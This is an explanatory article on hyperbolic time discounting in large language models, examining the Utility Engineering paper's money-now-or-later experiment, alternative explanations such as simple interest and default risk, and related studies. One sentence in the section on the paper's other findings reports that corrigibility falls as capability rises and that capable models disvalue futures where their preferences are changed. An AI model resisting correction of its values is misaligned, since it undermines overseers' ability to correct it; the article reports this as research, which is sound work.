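# Hyperbolic time discounting in the preferences of large language models

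## Discount curves and the paper that measured them in language models

Hyperbolic time discounting is a pattern of choice in which a month's delay takes a lot off the value of a reward due today but little off one that is already years away. In February 2025, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues reported in *Utility Engineering* that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, choose between money now and money later in roughly this pattern, and that the hyperbolic description fits more capable models better. Most of the authors work at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organization, and they presented the paper at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

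### Two ways to discount the future

The discount factor for a given delay is the present value of a reward that arrives after that delay, as a fraction of its value if it arrived now. Someone who is indifferent between $80 today and $100 in a year has a discount factor of 0.8 at twelve months. A discount curve plots the discount factor against the delay. It starts at 1 and usually falls.

Exponential discounting takes the same proportion off for every month of waiting:

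D(n) = exp(−rn)

Here n is the delay in months and r is the rate. The formula is compound interest in reverse. *It will be worth it, in the end* (Newall and Peacey, 2026) gives the example of a 10% annual rate, at which about $0.37 in the bank today becomes $1 in ten years, so $1 in ten years is worth about $0.37 today. The economist Paul Samuelson adapted the formula from finance to the theory of choice. He replaced money with utility, a number that is higher for outcomes the chooser prefers, and the bank's interest rate with a personal rate of impatience. On this account no value of r is the correct one, and a high r means only that the person is impatient.

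Hyperbolic discounting follows a different formula:

D(n) = 1/(1 + kn)

The constant k sets how steeply the curve drops at the start, but the monthly discount rate is no longer fixed. At a delay of n months, it equals k/(1 + kn), which shrinks as n grows. With k = 0.05, the first month of waiting lowers a reward's value by 4.8%, while extending a four-year delay by one month lowers it by about 1.4%.

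A chooser with that k who is offered $1,000 now or $1,500 in 12 months will take the $1,000. The discount factor at 12 months is 1/(1 + 0.6) = 0.625, so the $1,500 is worth only $937.50 today. If both payments are delayed by another 48 months, the $1,000 is worth 1000/3.4, or $294, and the $1,500 is worth 1500/4, or $375. The chooser now prefers to wait for the larger sum, although the amounts and the 12-month gap haven't changed. This change is called a preference reversal. It happens when the smaller payment is four months away, where both options are worth $833. Someone offered the delayed pair today will therefore plan to wait for the $1,500, but after 44 months will prefer the $1,000.

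An exponential chooser never does this. Let s be the delay before the smaller payment. The worth of the larger payment, divided by the worth of the smaller, is then

(1500 · exp(−r(s + 12))) / (1000 · exp(−rs)) = 1.5 · exp(−12r)

and s has dropped out. Whoever discounts at less than about 3.4% a month waits for the $1,500 at every distance, and whoever discounts faster takes the $1,000 at every distance. The table compares the hyperbolic chooser with an exponential one whose rate, about 3.9% a month, makes the two agree on the first pair.

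| Present worth of | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Exponential, r ≈ 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 now | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $1,500 in 12 months | $937.50 | $937.50 |
| $1,000 in 48 months | $294 | $153 |
| $1,500 in 60 months | $375 | $143 |

Economists call hyperbolic discounting time-inconsistent because the chooser reverses an earlier plan even though only time has passed. A constant discount rate rules out such reversals, which is a large part of its appeal as a standard of rational choice.

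People often discount hyperbolically. *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?* (Story, Vlaev and colleagues, 2014) reviews many experiments in which humans and animals discount the near future more steeply than the distant one. *The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) found consistent rates of five anomalies in choices over time among 13,629 people in 61 countries. One was present bias, the tendency to mind a given wait less when it starts later. But Newall and Peacey point out that many laboratory results do not fit the hyperbolic account. They note that choices vary from trial to trial and change with how the reward is described and whether it is money.

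A preference reversal does not by itself show that discounting is hyperbolic. Economists often use a simpler stand-in, quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which keeps the exponential formula but multiplies the value of every delayed reward by one extra factor. It also produces reversals, but only when the smaller reward is available immediately. Story and colleagues distinguish between a formula that describes choices and the process that produces them, a distinction that applies to machines as well as people. A hyperbola can fit a set of answers closely even if nothing in the chooser computes 1/(1 + kn).

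### How the paper gets from answers to utilities

*Utility Engineering* first appeared as a preprint on February 12, 2025, and its authors revised it a week later. The preprint has eleven authors, and the conference version has ten, who thank the eleventh, Adam Khoja, in the acknowledgments. The paper's thesis, which is much broader than discounting, is that language models have value systems, in the sense that a single utility function can account for a model's choices among hundreds of unrelated outcomes.

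A utility function exists when preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. The function represents the order of the chooser's preferences and need not describe any feeling or motive.

To learn what a model prefers, Mazeika and colleagues ask it forced-choice questions, which offer two options and accept only one of them as the answer. Their prompt presents the options as observations about the world, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and instructs the model to reply with only "A" or "B". The options are short sentences such as "You receive a kayak." The 500 options also include a 10% fall in global poverty, a job as a fry cook at McDonald's, an asteroid impact, and Japanese citizenship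 for some AIs.

A single answer is weak evidence, since a model's output varies between runs and can depend on which option comes first. The researchers therefore ask each question 20 times, 10 times in each order, and record the share of answers that favor each outcome. Answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, show why they use both orders. When the choice is between $3,000 and a car, it answers "A" whichever option is labeled A, so each option gets half the answers. It takes the money in both orders when the sum is $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000. The researchers interpret the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, which is open to dispute.

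These shares then go into a Thurstonian model, a statistical tool from psychology. It gives each outcome a normally distributed utility, with a mean μ and a variance σ², and supposes that on each occasion the chooser picks whichever outcome happens to draw the higher value. The difference between two independent normal variables is itself normal, so the probability of choosing x is

P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

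where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. If the means lie 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 0.84, which is about 17 answers out of 20. As the means move together or the variances grow, the expected count slides toward 10.

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, too many to ask every model about 20 times each, so the paper uses 8,965 of them. It starts with a random selection, fits the utilities, and then favors pairs of outcomes that have similar utilities and few comparisons so far. The fit has 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each outcome, and is tested on pairs left out of the fitting.

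### What the paper found, and where discounting belongs

The fitted utilities predict 92.0% of GPT-4o's choices on those held-out pairs. The same procedure predicts only 50.3% of the choices of a random chooser that answers "A" or "B" with equal probability, so the good fit is not just a product of having a thousand parameters to adjust. Across the 23 models in the main experiment, 18 of them open-source, accuracy rises with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that the paper uses to measure capability. The correlation is 0.756, which the paper reports as 75.6%. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, become rarer as capability increases and fall below 1% in the largest models.

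A model with coherent preferences over certain outcomes could still have incoherent preferences over uncertain ones, so the paper also tests lotteries. An even chance of $100 or nothing, for example, should have a utility equal to the average of the utilities of its two prizes. The gap between a lottery's utility and this expected value shrinks as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −87.4%. The correlation is weaker (−67.6%) when the model has to estimate the probabilities itself, as with the result of an upcoming election.

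Another test uses open questions instead of A-or-B choices, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum the model would save from a fire. The score, called utility maximization, is how often the model's answer is the option with the highest fitted utility. It has a correlation of 87.3% with MMLU and passes 60% in the largest models. This is some evidence that the utilities apply outside the A-or-B format. However, the model still only states a choice, and even the largest models often choose an option that does not have the highest fitted utility.

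The researchers also trained linear probes, simple predictors that take a network's internal activations as input, to recover the fitted utilities from some of the models. The probes did little better than chance in a model with one billion parameters, but came close to the accuracy of the full fit in one with 70 billion. This makes it harder to dismiss the utilities as a summary imposed from outside, though a probe shows only that the information is present, and a network can carry information that doesn't affect its choices. The correlations with MMLU don't show which differences between models make preferences more coherent, because the models differ in size, developer and training all at once.

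The paper then examines what models' utilities contain and finds that more capable models have more similar utilities, which it hypothesizes is due to overlapping training data. It also uses GPT-4o's choices to calculate exchange rates between human lives, including roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. Critics have challenged this result. The paper also reports that corrigibility, the willingness to accept changes to one's values, falls as capability rises (a correlation of −64.0%). More capable models tend to give lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences have reversed, though the paper notes that this does not show that current models actively resist such changes.

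The last part of the paper is about controlling these preferences. The authors fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on the votes of a simulated citizen assembly, and its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. So ordinary fine-tuning can change these preferences substantially, at least in a small model.

Discounting is one of the case studies of what models value, along with exchange rates and corrigibility, and is not a test of whether their preferences are coherent. It would make a poor test of coherence, because a model could pass every test of completeness and transitivity while discounting along either curve. On any given day, the hyperbolic chooser in the worked example ranks $1,000 now first, then $1,500 in 12 months, then $1,500 in 60 months, and $1,000 in 48 months last, with no gaps or cycles. Its preferences become inconsistent only as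 time passes. The hyperbolic result is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that models have coherent utilities, but it does bear on how closely a model resembles the economist's rational agent, who discounts at a constant rate.

The 92.0% accuracy figure does not apply to discounting either, because the discounting experiment used separate questions about money and fitted separate curves to the answers. The preprint covers this experiment in a section of the main text. The conference version moves it to an appendix, along with exchange rates and corrigibility, and keeps two sentences about it in the body. *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter account of the work for non-technical readers, covers the valuation of lives, political bias and self-preservation, but not discounting.

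## The experiment: $1,000 now or more money later

To measure a model's discount curve, Mazeika and colleagues ask it to choose between $1,000 now and another sum later. The later sum is $1,000 times a multiplier m between 0.5 and 30, and it arrives after n months, with n between 1 and 60. For example, a question might offer $1,000 now or $2,000 in a year. The range includes multipliers below 1, which offer less money later, because a model that doesn't mind waiting at all is indifferent at m = 1, and locating that point takes questions on both sides of it.

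### From choices to a curve

At any one delay, a model should choose the later sum more often as m grows. The researchers fit a logistic function, an S-shaped curve, to the answers at each delay. In its simplest form this is

P(later) = 1/(1 + exp(−s(m − M)))

where s sets how abruptly the answers switch and M is the multiplier at which the model picks each option half the time. That multiplier is the indifference point, M(n). Suppose the fit at 12 months gives M = 1.6 and s = 5. The model then accepts $1,000 in a year about 5% of the time, $1,500 about 38% of the time and $2,000 about 88% of the time. It finds $1,600 in a year exactly as good as $1,000 now, so its discount factor at 12 months is 1/1.6, or 0.625. Plotting 1/M(n) against n gives the model's discount curve.

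The researchers then fit the exponential and hyperbolic formulas to these points and compare their mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the points and the fitted curve. Each formula has one adjustable constant, r or k, so the hyperbola can't fit better just because it has more constants to adjust. As the paper describes it, the procedure doesn't use the Thurstonian utilities.

The researchers exclude from the main analysis any model whose answers don't produce a consistent discount curve, so the result describes only models that have one. They list 33 chat models for most of their experiments, but in describing this experiment they don't give the criterion for consistency or the number of models left. They may have excluded many. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), a later study of delay choices, most models lacked the orderly response to delay and premium that discounting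 predicts.

The ceiling of 30 may also have affected which models stayed in, though the paper doesn't discuss this. If a chooser wants $2,000 after one year, exponential discounting implies that it wants $32,000 after five, which is more than the largest offer, while hyperbolic discounting implies only $6,000. The experiment can therefore measure the preferences of a fairly impatient hyperbolic chooser up to 60 months, but not those of an exponential chooser who is equally impatient over the first year.

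### What the fits show

The hyperbola fits GPT-4o's measured points closely, while the exponential fits them poorly. Across the remaining models, the hyperbolic error has a correlation of −57.6% with scores on MMLU, a knowledge test used as a proxy for capability, and the exponential error has a correlation of 9.3%. The paper plots the errors on a scale from 0.02 to 0.08, so a typical curve is off from the measured value of a future dollar by a few cents.

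Mazeika and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting becomes more accurate with scale, "whereas exponential fits become less accurate." The data support the first claim much better than the second, because the exponential fits show no detectable trend in either direction. MMLU's correlation with hyperbolic error is −57.6%, which means it accounts for about a third of the variation in that error. Its correlation with exponential error is 9.3%, which accounts for less than 1%. Even if all 33 models had been kept in the analysis, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about −77% to −29% for the hyperbolic correlation and from −26% to 42% for the exponential one. These intervals are not in the paper, and they are probably too narrow because they treat the models as independent, although 14 of the 33 belong to two generations of Alibaba's Qwen family.

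Random scatter worsens both fits, so if capable models were only less erratic than weak ones, both errors should fall as MMLU rises. Only the hyperbolic error falls, which suggests that the shape of the curve changes too.

However, a difference in steepness could weaken that inference. If a chooser follows a perfect hyperbola with k = 0.05, measured every six months up to 60 months, the best-fitting exponential misses the points by about 0.05 on average. With k = 0.01, it misses by only about 0.01, because a shallow hyperbola and a shallow exponential are hard to tell apart. The exponential error therefore depends on how impatient a model is as well as on the shape of its curve. Separating the two would require the value of k for each model, which the paper's account of the experiment doesn't give.

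### Simple interest

The hyperbola has a more mundane interpretation, which the paper doesn't consider. If the discount factor is 1/(1 + kn), the indifference point is

M(n) = 1 + kn

which is the formula for simple interest. With k = 0.05, the chooser wants an extra $50 for each month of waiting, however long the wait has already been. The exponential formula gives M(n) = exp(rn), which is compound interest. The table shows the sums that each chooser would accept instead of $1,000 now, with r set so that the two agree at 12 months.

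| Delay | Hyperbolic, k = 0.05 | Exponential, r ≈ 0.039 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $1,050 | $1,040 |
| 12 months | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 24 months | $2,200 | $2,560 |
| 36 months | $2,800 | $4,096 |
| 48 months | $3,400 | $6,554 |
| 60 months | $4,000 | $10,486 |

The gap in the last row is what a saver would gain by reinvesting. An account that pays 5% a month in simple interest turns $1,000 into $4,000 over five years, but a saver who closes the account every 12 months and deposits the balance in a new one ends up with $10,486. *The Arithmetic of Discounting* similarly argues that if banks discounted hyperbolically, a financier could make money by trading long-term debt against short-term debt.

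A model that worked out a fair return by simple interest would therefore produce a perfect hyperbola even if it had no preference about waiting. If the researchers used the paper's standard A-or-B question here, it would encourage this because the model would have no room to write out a calculation, and adding $50 a month is easier than raising 1.6 to the fifth power, as compound interest would require.

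People make related mistakes. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, gave subjects choices about delayed money and matching problems that involved no delay. In a matching problem, a subject might value $50 that "shrinks" by 4% twelve times and is then paid at once. The right answer is $30.64, and any valuation that isn't exponential loses money. Subjects undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, which is the hyperbolic pattern. The pattern was about as strong as when the delays were real. Subjects who were confident in their choices about real delays discounted almost exponentially.

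If language models made the same mistake, though, more capable ones should make it less often, and their curves should move toward the exponential. The correlations with MMLU show no such shift, so calculation errors alone are a poor explanation of the trend. A better explanation is that models might use simple interest as a rule of thumb. Weak models might apply no rule reliably, while stronger ones might apply this easy rule consistently, which would make the hyperbolic fit improve with capability, as the paper reports.

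Another possibility is that models reproduce what they have read about people. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) shows an exchange in which a model attributes its answer to research on human hyperbolic discounting and denies having any preference of its own. This explanation is weak evidence of how the model arrived at the answer, but it confirms that models can identify a typical human response.

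### How much weight on the future?

In the February 2025 preprint, Mazeika and colleagues call the emergence of hyperbolic discounting "highly significant, as it implies these models place considerable weight on future value." The conference version keeps this sentence in its appendix, but the summary in its main text uses a milder phrase, "nontrivial weight on future outcomes."

Neither conclusion follows from the shape of the curve. The value of a distant reward depends on k, and a hyperbola with a large k can be very steep. At k = 1 per month, a reward 60 months away keeps less than 2% of its value, while for an exponential chooser with r = 0.01 per month it keeps 55%. The hyperbola falls more slowly in the long run, so it eventually overtakes any exponential, but in this example that takes about 54 years, and the longest delay in the experiment is five years.

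The claim has some basis if the two curves agree at a short delay. In the table above, they agree at 12 months, but at 60 months the hyperbolic chooser values a future dollar at 25 cents and the exponential chooser values it at less than 10 cents. By that comparison, a hyperbolic discounter does care more about the distant future than an exponential discounter who is equally patient over the first year. But both choosers are hypothetical, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4o or any other model is patient. That depends on the steepness of the model's discount curve, which *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports for several models using a questionnaire designed for people.

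Even a value of k would measure how the model discounts dollars, not utility. If the utility of money rises with its square root, $4,000 is only twice as good as $1,000. A chooser who demands $4,000 in 60 months instead of $1,000 now then has a discount factor of 0.5 for utility, although the paper's method would give 0.25. The paper uses a logarithmic utility curve, on which each additional unit adds less utility, to calculate exchange rates between other goods, but it doesn't apply such a correction to money here.

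### Risk instead of impatience

A chooser may also require more money to wait because the later payment might never come. If the risk of losing it has a constant hazard rate of λ per month, the probability of receiving it after n months is exp(−λn). Someone who doesn't mind waiting but allows for this risk therefore discounts exponentially.

The result changes if the chooser doesn't know λ. Peter Sozou, an evolutionary theorist, showed in 1998 that averaging over possible hazard rates can produce a hyperbola, a result that *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* explains with the example of a lender unsure how reliable a debtor is. If the lender gives each rate λ the weight (1/k)exp(−λ/k), the average probability of payment is

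∫₀^∞ (1/k) exp(−λ/k) exp(−λn) dλ = 1/(1 + kn)

With k = 0.05, the expected hazard rate starts at 5% a month. A debtor who is still solvent after 60 months is probably one of the safer ones, so the expected rate falls to 1.25% by then. *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards* notes that this account does not involve any aversion to waiting.

The preference reversal also disappears if the chooser's discounting reflects only uncertainty about default. In the earlier example, the chooser plans to wait for the $1,500 in month 60 but takes the $1,000 when month 48 arrives. If discounting reflects only this uncertainty and no default has happened by month 48, the chooser's updated estimate gives the $1,500 an 85% chance of arriving 12 months later. Its expected value is then $1,275, so the chooser sticks to the plan and waits. The discount curve measured today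 therefore doesn't show whether a chooser will reverse.

Mazeika and colleagues support the parallel with people by citing a 2005 article that discusses this problem, Dasgupta and Maskin's *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*. Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's account predicts that people will become more patient as a reward approaches, whereas people who spend their Christmas savings early become less patient. They distinguish two meanings of "hyperbolic discounting." The first concerns different choices at a single moment, such as a choice between two near rewards and a choice between two distant ones. The second concerns a single choice that someone faces again as time passes. The language-model experiment measures choices at a single moment, so its curve is hyperbolic in the first sense, but the experiment doesn't test the second.

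Dasgupta and Maskin propose that reversals come instead from uncertainty about when a reward will arrive. Their example is a blackbird that can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush. The blackberries are worth more but will probably ripen later, and either fruit may ripen early. At first the bird does best to watch the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. As days pass and neither fruit ripens, the chance of early ripening shrinks. This lowers the expected value of watching the blackberries more than that of watching the raspberries, because the blackberries are worth more, and eventually the bird gains by reversing its preference. On this theory, animals evolved urges that suit such situations, and the urges lead to bad choices only when the timing is more certain than usual.

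The experiment did not control what language models assume about money, so it is unknown whether they make any such assumption. The researchers acknowledge a version of this problem among their paper's general limitations, noting that their questions set no common background and that each model may fill it in differently. For money, that background includes interest, inflation and the reliability of the payer. At an annual interest rate of 5%, $1,000 grows to $1,276 in five years, so a model that requires exactly that much to wait five years may be showing no impatience. A constant interest or inflation rate would make the discount curve steeper but leave it exponential, while uncertainty about the payer could make it both steeper and hyperbolic.

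### Curves and questions the experiment left out

Comparing two formulas can only show which of the two is better. The most obvious omission is the quasi-hyperbolic formula, β·exp(−rn) with β below 1, which Cheung (2024) treats as a separate model from the hyperbolic one.

The paper's method could easily misclassify quasi-hyperbolic discounting as hyperbolic. For a quasi-hyperbolic chooser with β = 0.8 and r = 0.02, measured every six months up to 60 months, the best-fitting hyperbola is off by about 0.02 on average and the best-fitting exponential by about 0.05. The comparison would therefore label this chooser hyperbolic, with an error at the low end of the scale on which the paper plots its results. Very short delays would help distinguish the two. After one month, this chooser's discount factor has dropped to 0.78, while the fitted hyperbola is still near 0.96. The researchers' delays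 start at one month, but they report no test for such a drop.

Research on people gives another reason for caution. In *"Economics and Psychology"?*, Rubinstein (2003) argues that the kind of evidence economists use to reject constant discounting can reject hyperbolic discounting just as easily. The choices in Rubinstein's experiments fit neither kind of discounting as well as they fit a procedure in which people judge how similar the sums are and how similar the dates are.

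Another limitation is that the experiment uses only one starting sum, $1,000. Dasgupta and Maskin mention experiments in which larger rewards lose proportionally less of their value to delay than smaller ones. If language models share this tendency, it could by itself make the measured curve more hyperbolic, because the sums near the indifference point are larger at longer delays. Varying the starting sum would help check for this. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) varies it by multiplying both amounts by the same factor.

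Finally, every question includes money now, so the experiment can't observe a preference reversal, which involves two delayed rewards. Predicting a reversal from the curve requires assuming that the model would apply the same curve from any starting date. Enke and colleagues recommend against inferring present bias from the shape of a discount curve. When they did so with problems that involved no delay, they estimated β = 0.85, apparently strong evidence of present bias. They advise researchers to delay both payments by the same amount and see whether the choice changes.

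## Other tests of how models weigh delay

Several other groups have asked language models to choose between receiving money sooner and receiving it later. They disagree about whether models are patient, and most of their results provide little evidence about the shape of the discount curve. Converting every answer into a value of k, for example, assumes that the curve is hyperbolic.

### Studies that assume the curve

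Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, asked nine models to choose between $1,000 later and an immediate sum of $0 to $1,000. The delay ranged from one month to 50 years. The researchers asked each of 217 questions 100 times, and treated the immediate sum at which the answers split evenly as the present value of the delayed $1,000.

Models first had to pass a competence test, which required them to prefer some money to none and to give the $1,000 a lower present value as the delay grew. Six of the nine failed. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2.1 and two of the Llama 2 models sometimes chose $0 now over a positive sum later, and the other two gave values that did not fall steadily with delay. The three that passed, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, all discounted more steeply than the people in the 1991 experiment on which this one was based.

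A hyperbola accounted for 99% of the variation in GPT-4's values, 97% for GPT-4 Turbo and 57% for Gemini. Even the first two figures are not strong evidence of hyperbolic discounting, because the paper fits no other curve and an exponential can fit nearly as well. For example, if values follow a perfect hyperbola with k = 0.05 per month and are sampled at 1, 6 and 12 months and at 5, 10, 25 and 50 years, the best-fitting exponential still accounts for about 96% of the variation. Yet that exponential gives $1,000 in ten years a value of $35 instead of $143.

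*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* reports the opposite result about patience. Its authors gave models the Kirby questionnaire, 27 choices that psychologists use to compare the impatience of different groups of people. One item offers $54 today or $55 in 117 days. A hyperbolic chooser is indifferent between the two if

k = (55/54 − 1)/117 = 0.00016 per day

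so anyone who takes the $54 must have a higher k, and anyone who waits must have a lower one. Each item has its own break-even value, and together the answers confine k to a narrow range. The scoring assumes the hyperbolic formula throughout. An exponential chooser who filled in the questionnaire would also receive a k, and nothing in the score would reveal the mistake.

The models' values of k were below 0.005, between an eighth and a third of the human comparison group's 0.013. These values are daily, so multiplying by 30.4 converts them to the monthly k used in the earlier examples, about 0.40 for the people and 0.05 to 0.13 for the models. The most patient models therefore had roughly the same k as the hypothetical chooser who wants $1,600 in a year instead of $1,000 now. The least patient would want about $2,600, and the typical person about $5,700. These amounts extrapolate well beyond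 the questionnaire, which covers delays up to about six months and rewards up to about $85.

The two studies may not conflict as much as they seem to, because they compare models with different groups of people. Since people discount large sums less steeply, the subjects offered about $1,000 were probably more patient than those offered about $85 or less. The studies also tested different generations of models. Neither result is evidence that models discount hyperbolically, and *Temporal Preference Concepts* treats the shape of the discount curve in language models as an open question.

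### An interest rate for each delay

Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, used a test whose results could contradict hyperbolic discounting. They told 16 models, the newest from November 2025, to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years, and to explain the choice. They asked each question 20 times, with the options reversed in half of them. They found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices separately for each delay.

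A constant discount rate would fit an exponential curve, and a rate that fell with each longer delay would fit a hyperbola. The rate falls between one month and six months in 14 of the 16 models, but rises between one year and five years in 12 of them. Only Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate falls with each longer delay.

The table gives the rates for three models. The rows for hypothetical choosers use continuous compounding and do not come from the paper.

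| Implied annual rate | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| Hyperbola that matches GPT-4o at 5 years | 7.0% | 6.9% | 6.8% | 6.0% |
| Constant 5.8% plus a flat $0.60 | 12.9% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 5.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% |
| Hyperbola that matches Gemini at 5 years | 11.3% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 9.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% |

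GPT-4o's discount rate halves between one month and six months, then hardly changes. A hyperbola this shallow falls far too gradually to match that early drop. Even Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose later rates are close to a hyperbola's, has a one-month rate more than twice as high as the curve predicts.

Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could reflect switching costs, and mention the hyperbolic account of Mazeika and colleagues as an alternative. A fixed cost would offset much of the return from waiting one month but almost none of the return from waiting five years. If GPT-4o's choices reflected a fixed cost of 60 cents for any wait and a constant discount rate of 5.8% a year, its rates would be close to the measured ones. In the one trial out of 20 in which Gemini 3 Pro Preview chose $100 now over $105 in a month, its explanation was partly that $5 would not repay most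 users for waiting and keeping track of the payment. It also cited the risk of default and the usefulness of ready cash. Such an explanation is weak evidence for switching costs, but the GPT-4o calculation is also consistent with them.

For the most patient models, this test can't distinguish between the two curves. At 5% a year, $100 grows in five years to $125 with simple interest and to about $128 with compound interest, and GPT-5's rates are compatible with either. Neighboring one-year offers also differ by $1, or one percentage point, so GPT-5's rise from 4.7% to 4.9% means little. However, six of the 12 rises between one year and five years exceed one point, and five of those six are from Claude models.

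In a separate test, the researchers checked whether models use simple interest because compound interest is too hard for them. They told 15 of the models to follow a stated annual rate, continuously compounded, and offered them sums close to the break-even point. Every model chose correctly at least 94% of the time, so these models can handle compound interest when they know the rate and can reason before answering. The test does not show what they do when they may answer only "A" or "B".

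Mazeika and colleagues also tested GPT-4o, and in their experiment a hyperbola fitted its answers closely while an exponential fitted them poorly. In *EconEvals*, both curves fit GPT-4o's rates well. Once the rates are converted to discount factors, each curve is within half a cent on the dollar of them on average, and the exponential is slightly closer. GPT-4o probably discounted much more steeply in the earlier experiment, since the two formulas differ visibly only when discounting is steep or the delays are very long.

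### Do models respond to delay in an orderly way?

Discounting of any shape requires that a longer wait needs more compensation. *Sparks of Rationality* tests this by fitting a single formula to choices that vary in both delay and premium:

P(later) = σ(b₀ + b₁d + b₂p)

d is the delay between the two payments, p is the extra money as a fraction of the sooner sum, and σ is the logistic function. The model is indifferent between the payments when the expression in brackets equals zero, at p = −(b₀ + b₁d)/b₂, so the required premium is linear in the delay. If b₀ is zero, this is the simple-interest formula again, which is a hyperbola with k = −b₁/b₂. The fit can't distinguish a hyperbola from an exponential, but it can show if the required premium falls with delay instead of rising.

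Qwen3-4B, a small open model, required less extra money for longer delays, even when it reasoned before answering. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as expected, though it discounted only weakly over short ones. Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when it chose between gambles and certain sums, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failure with delays.

*Temporal Preference Concepts* reports a similar failure with deadlines. A related model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, had to choose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, given a deadline for when the money had to be available. When the deadline was between one and five years away, only the $20,000 could arrive in time, but the model still chose the ten-year payment 47% to 53% of the time. Its answers depended mainly on which option was listed first, and raising the later sum from $100,000 to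 $500,000 made almost no difference. Of the 30 models tested, only frontier systems, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the payment that could meet the deadline at least 95% of the time.

A discount rate fitted to a model that ignores dates or sums would be meaningless. These failures therefore support Mazeika and colleagues' decision to leave out models without a consistent curve. They also suggest that most of the excluded models were small. If so, the reported trend across the capability scale would rest on fewer models at the low end.

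An earlier evaluation, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024), tested 20 models for 30 biases, including hyperbolic discounting. Each test used two versions of a management decision that differed in a way chosen to bring out the bias. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and positive scores meant a bias in the same direction as humans'. Each bias had 1,000 tests, made from 200 scenarios with five variations each.

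The average score for hyperbolic discounting was 0.24, compared with zero for random answers. GPT-4o scored 0.22, and the scores ranged from 0.00 for Llama 3.2 1B to 0.80 for Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model. The Llama results give some support to the idea that scores rise with capability, since the two largest models scored about 0.4 and the three smallest 0.14 or less. The pattern was reversed in other families, where GPT-3.5 Turbo scored higher than GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash higher than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the smaller Gemma 2 model higher than the larger one.

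The models answered on graded scales, so these scores do not show how often preferences reversed. A positive average can come from many slight shifts or from a few complete reversals. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, and several had successors within a year.

### Changing a model's patience

*Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* tests whether a model's discount rate is a fixed property by measuring how much instructions change it. The study gave 12 models a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment, with sums of about 20 cents and delays of a few weeks. The later payment became gradually more attractive down the list, and each model was asked for the number of the first question where it would choose to wait. The study then repeated the test after telling the models to be future-oriented or present-oriented.

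This list can produce discount factors from 0.62 to 0.95, so the largest possible shift is 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, both reasoning models, shifted by nearly that much. They also became more patient in the role of a finance minister and less patient in an imagined disaster. GPT-4o shifted the wrong way, becoming less patient when told to look to the future. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer in every trial, whatever the instruction.

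Here, an answer that never changes more likely reflects a habit of choosing a particular number than a stable preference. A large shift after an instruction to be future-oriented doesn't show that a model is inconsistent, because the instruction is a good reason to answer differently. GPT-4o's result is harder to reconcile with a meaningful discount rate, and its answers to the same question were also widely scattered.

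*Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* changes the model's internal activations instead of its instructions. The researchers recorded Qwen3-32B's activations on pairs of short-term and long-term answers, such as what a team can deliver in 30 days and where it wants to be in ten years. They subtracted the average activations for one type of answer from the average for the other, then added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it answered new questions. In these questions, a user asked whether to take an offer of money now or more money later.

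Across 12 delays from one hour to ten years, the unmodified model was indifferent between the two payments when the later one was, on average, 2.67 times the immediate one. Pushing the activations toward the long term lowered this average to 1.12, and pushing them toward the short term raised it to 8.34. At ten years, the indifference points of the two altered versions differed by a factor of more than 56. The actual gap is larger, because the short-term version took the immediate money even when the later payment was 100 times as large. Pushing the activations equally hard in random directions had smaller effects, which did not consistently raise or lower the indifference point.

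The researchers acknowledge that long-term answers also tend to be more abstract and strategic, so the direction may represent more than time preference. The strongest changes were also large relative to the model's normal activations. But the direction came from questions that didn't involve money, so its effect on money choices suggests that a model's discounting draws on a broader distinction between short-term and long-term thinking. If so, context could easily shift the discount rate.

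*Temporal Preference Concepts* found that writing out the reasoning steps before answering made a four-billion-parameter model more biased toward the present but made an eight-billion-parameter model more patient.

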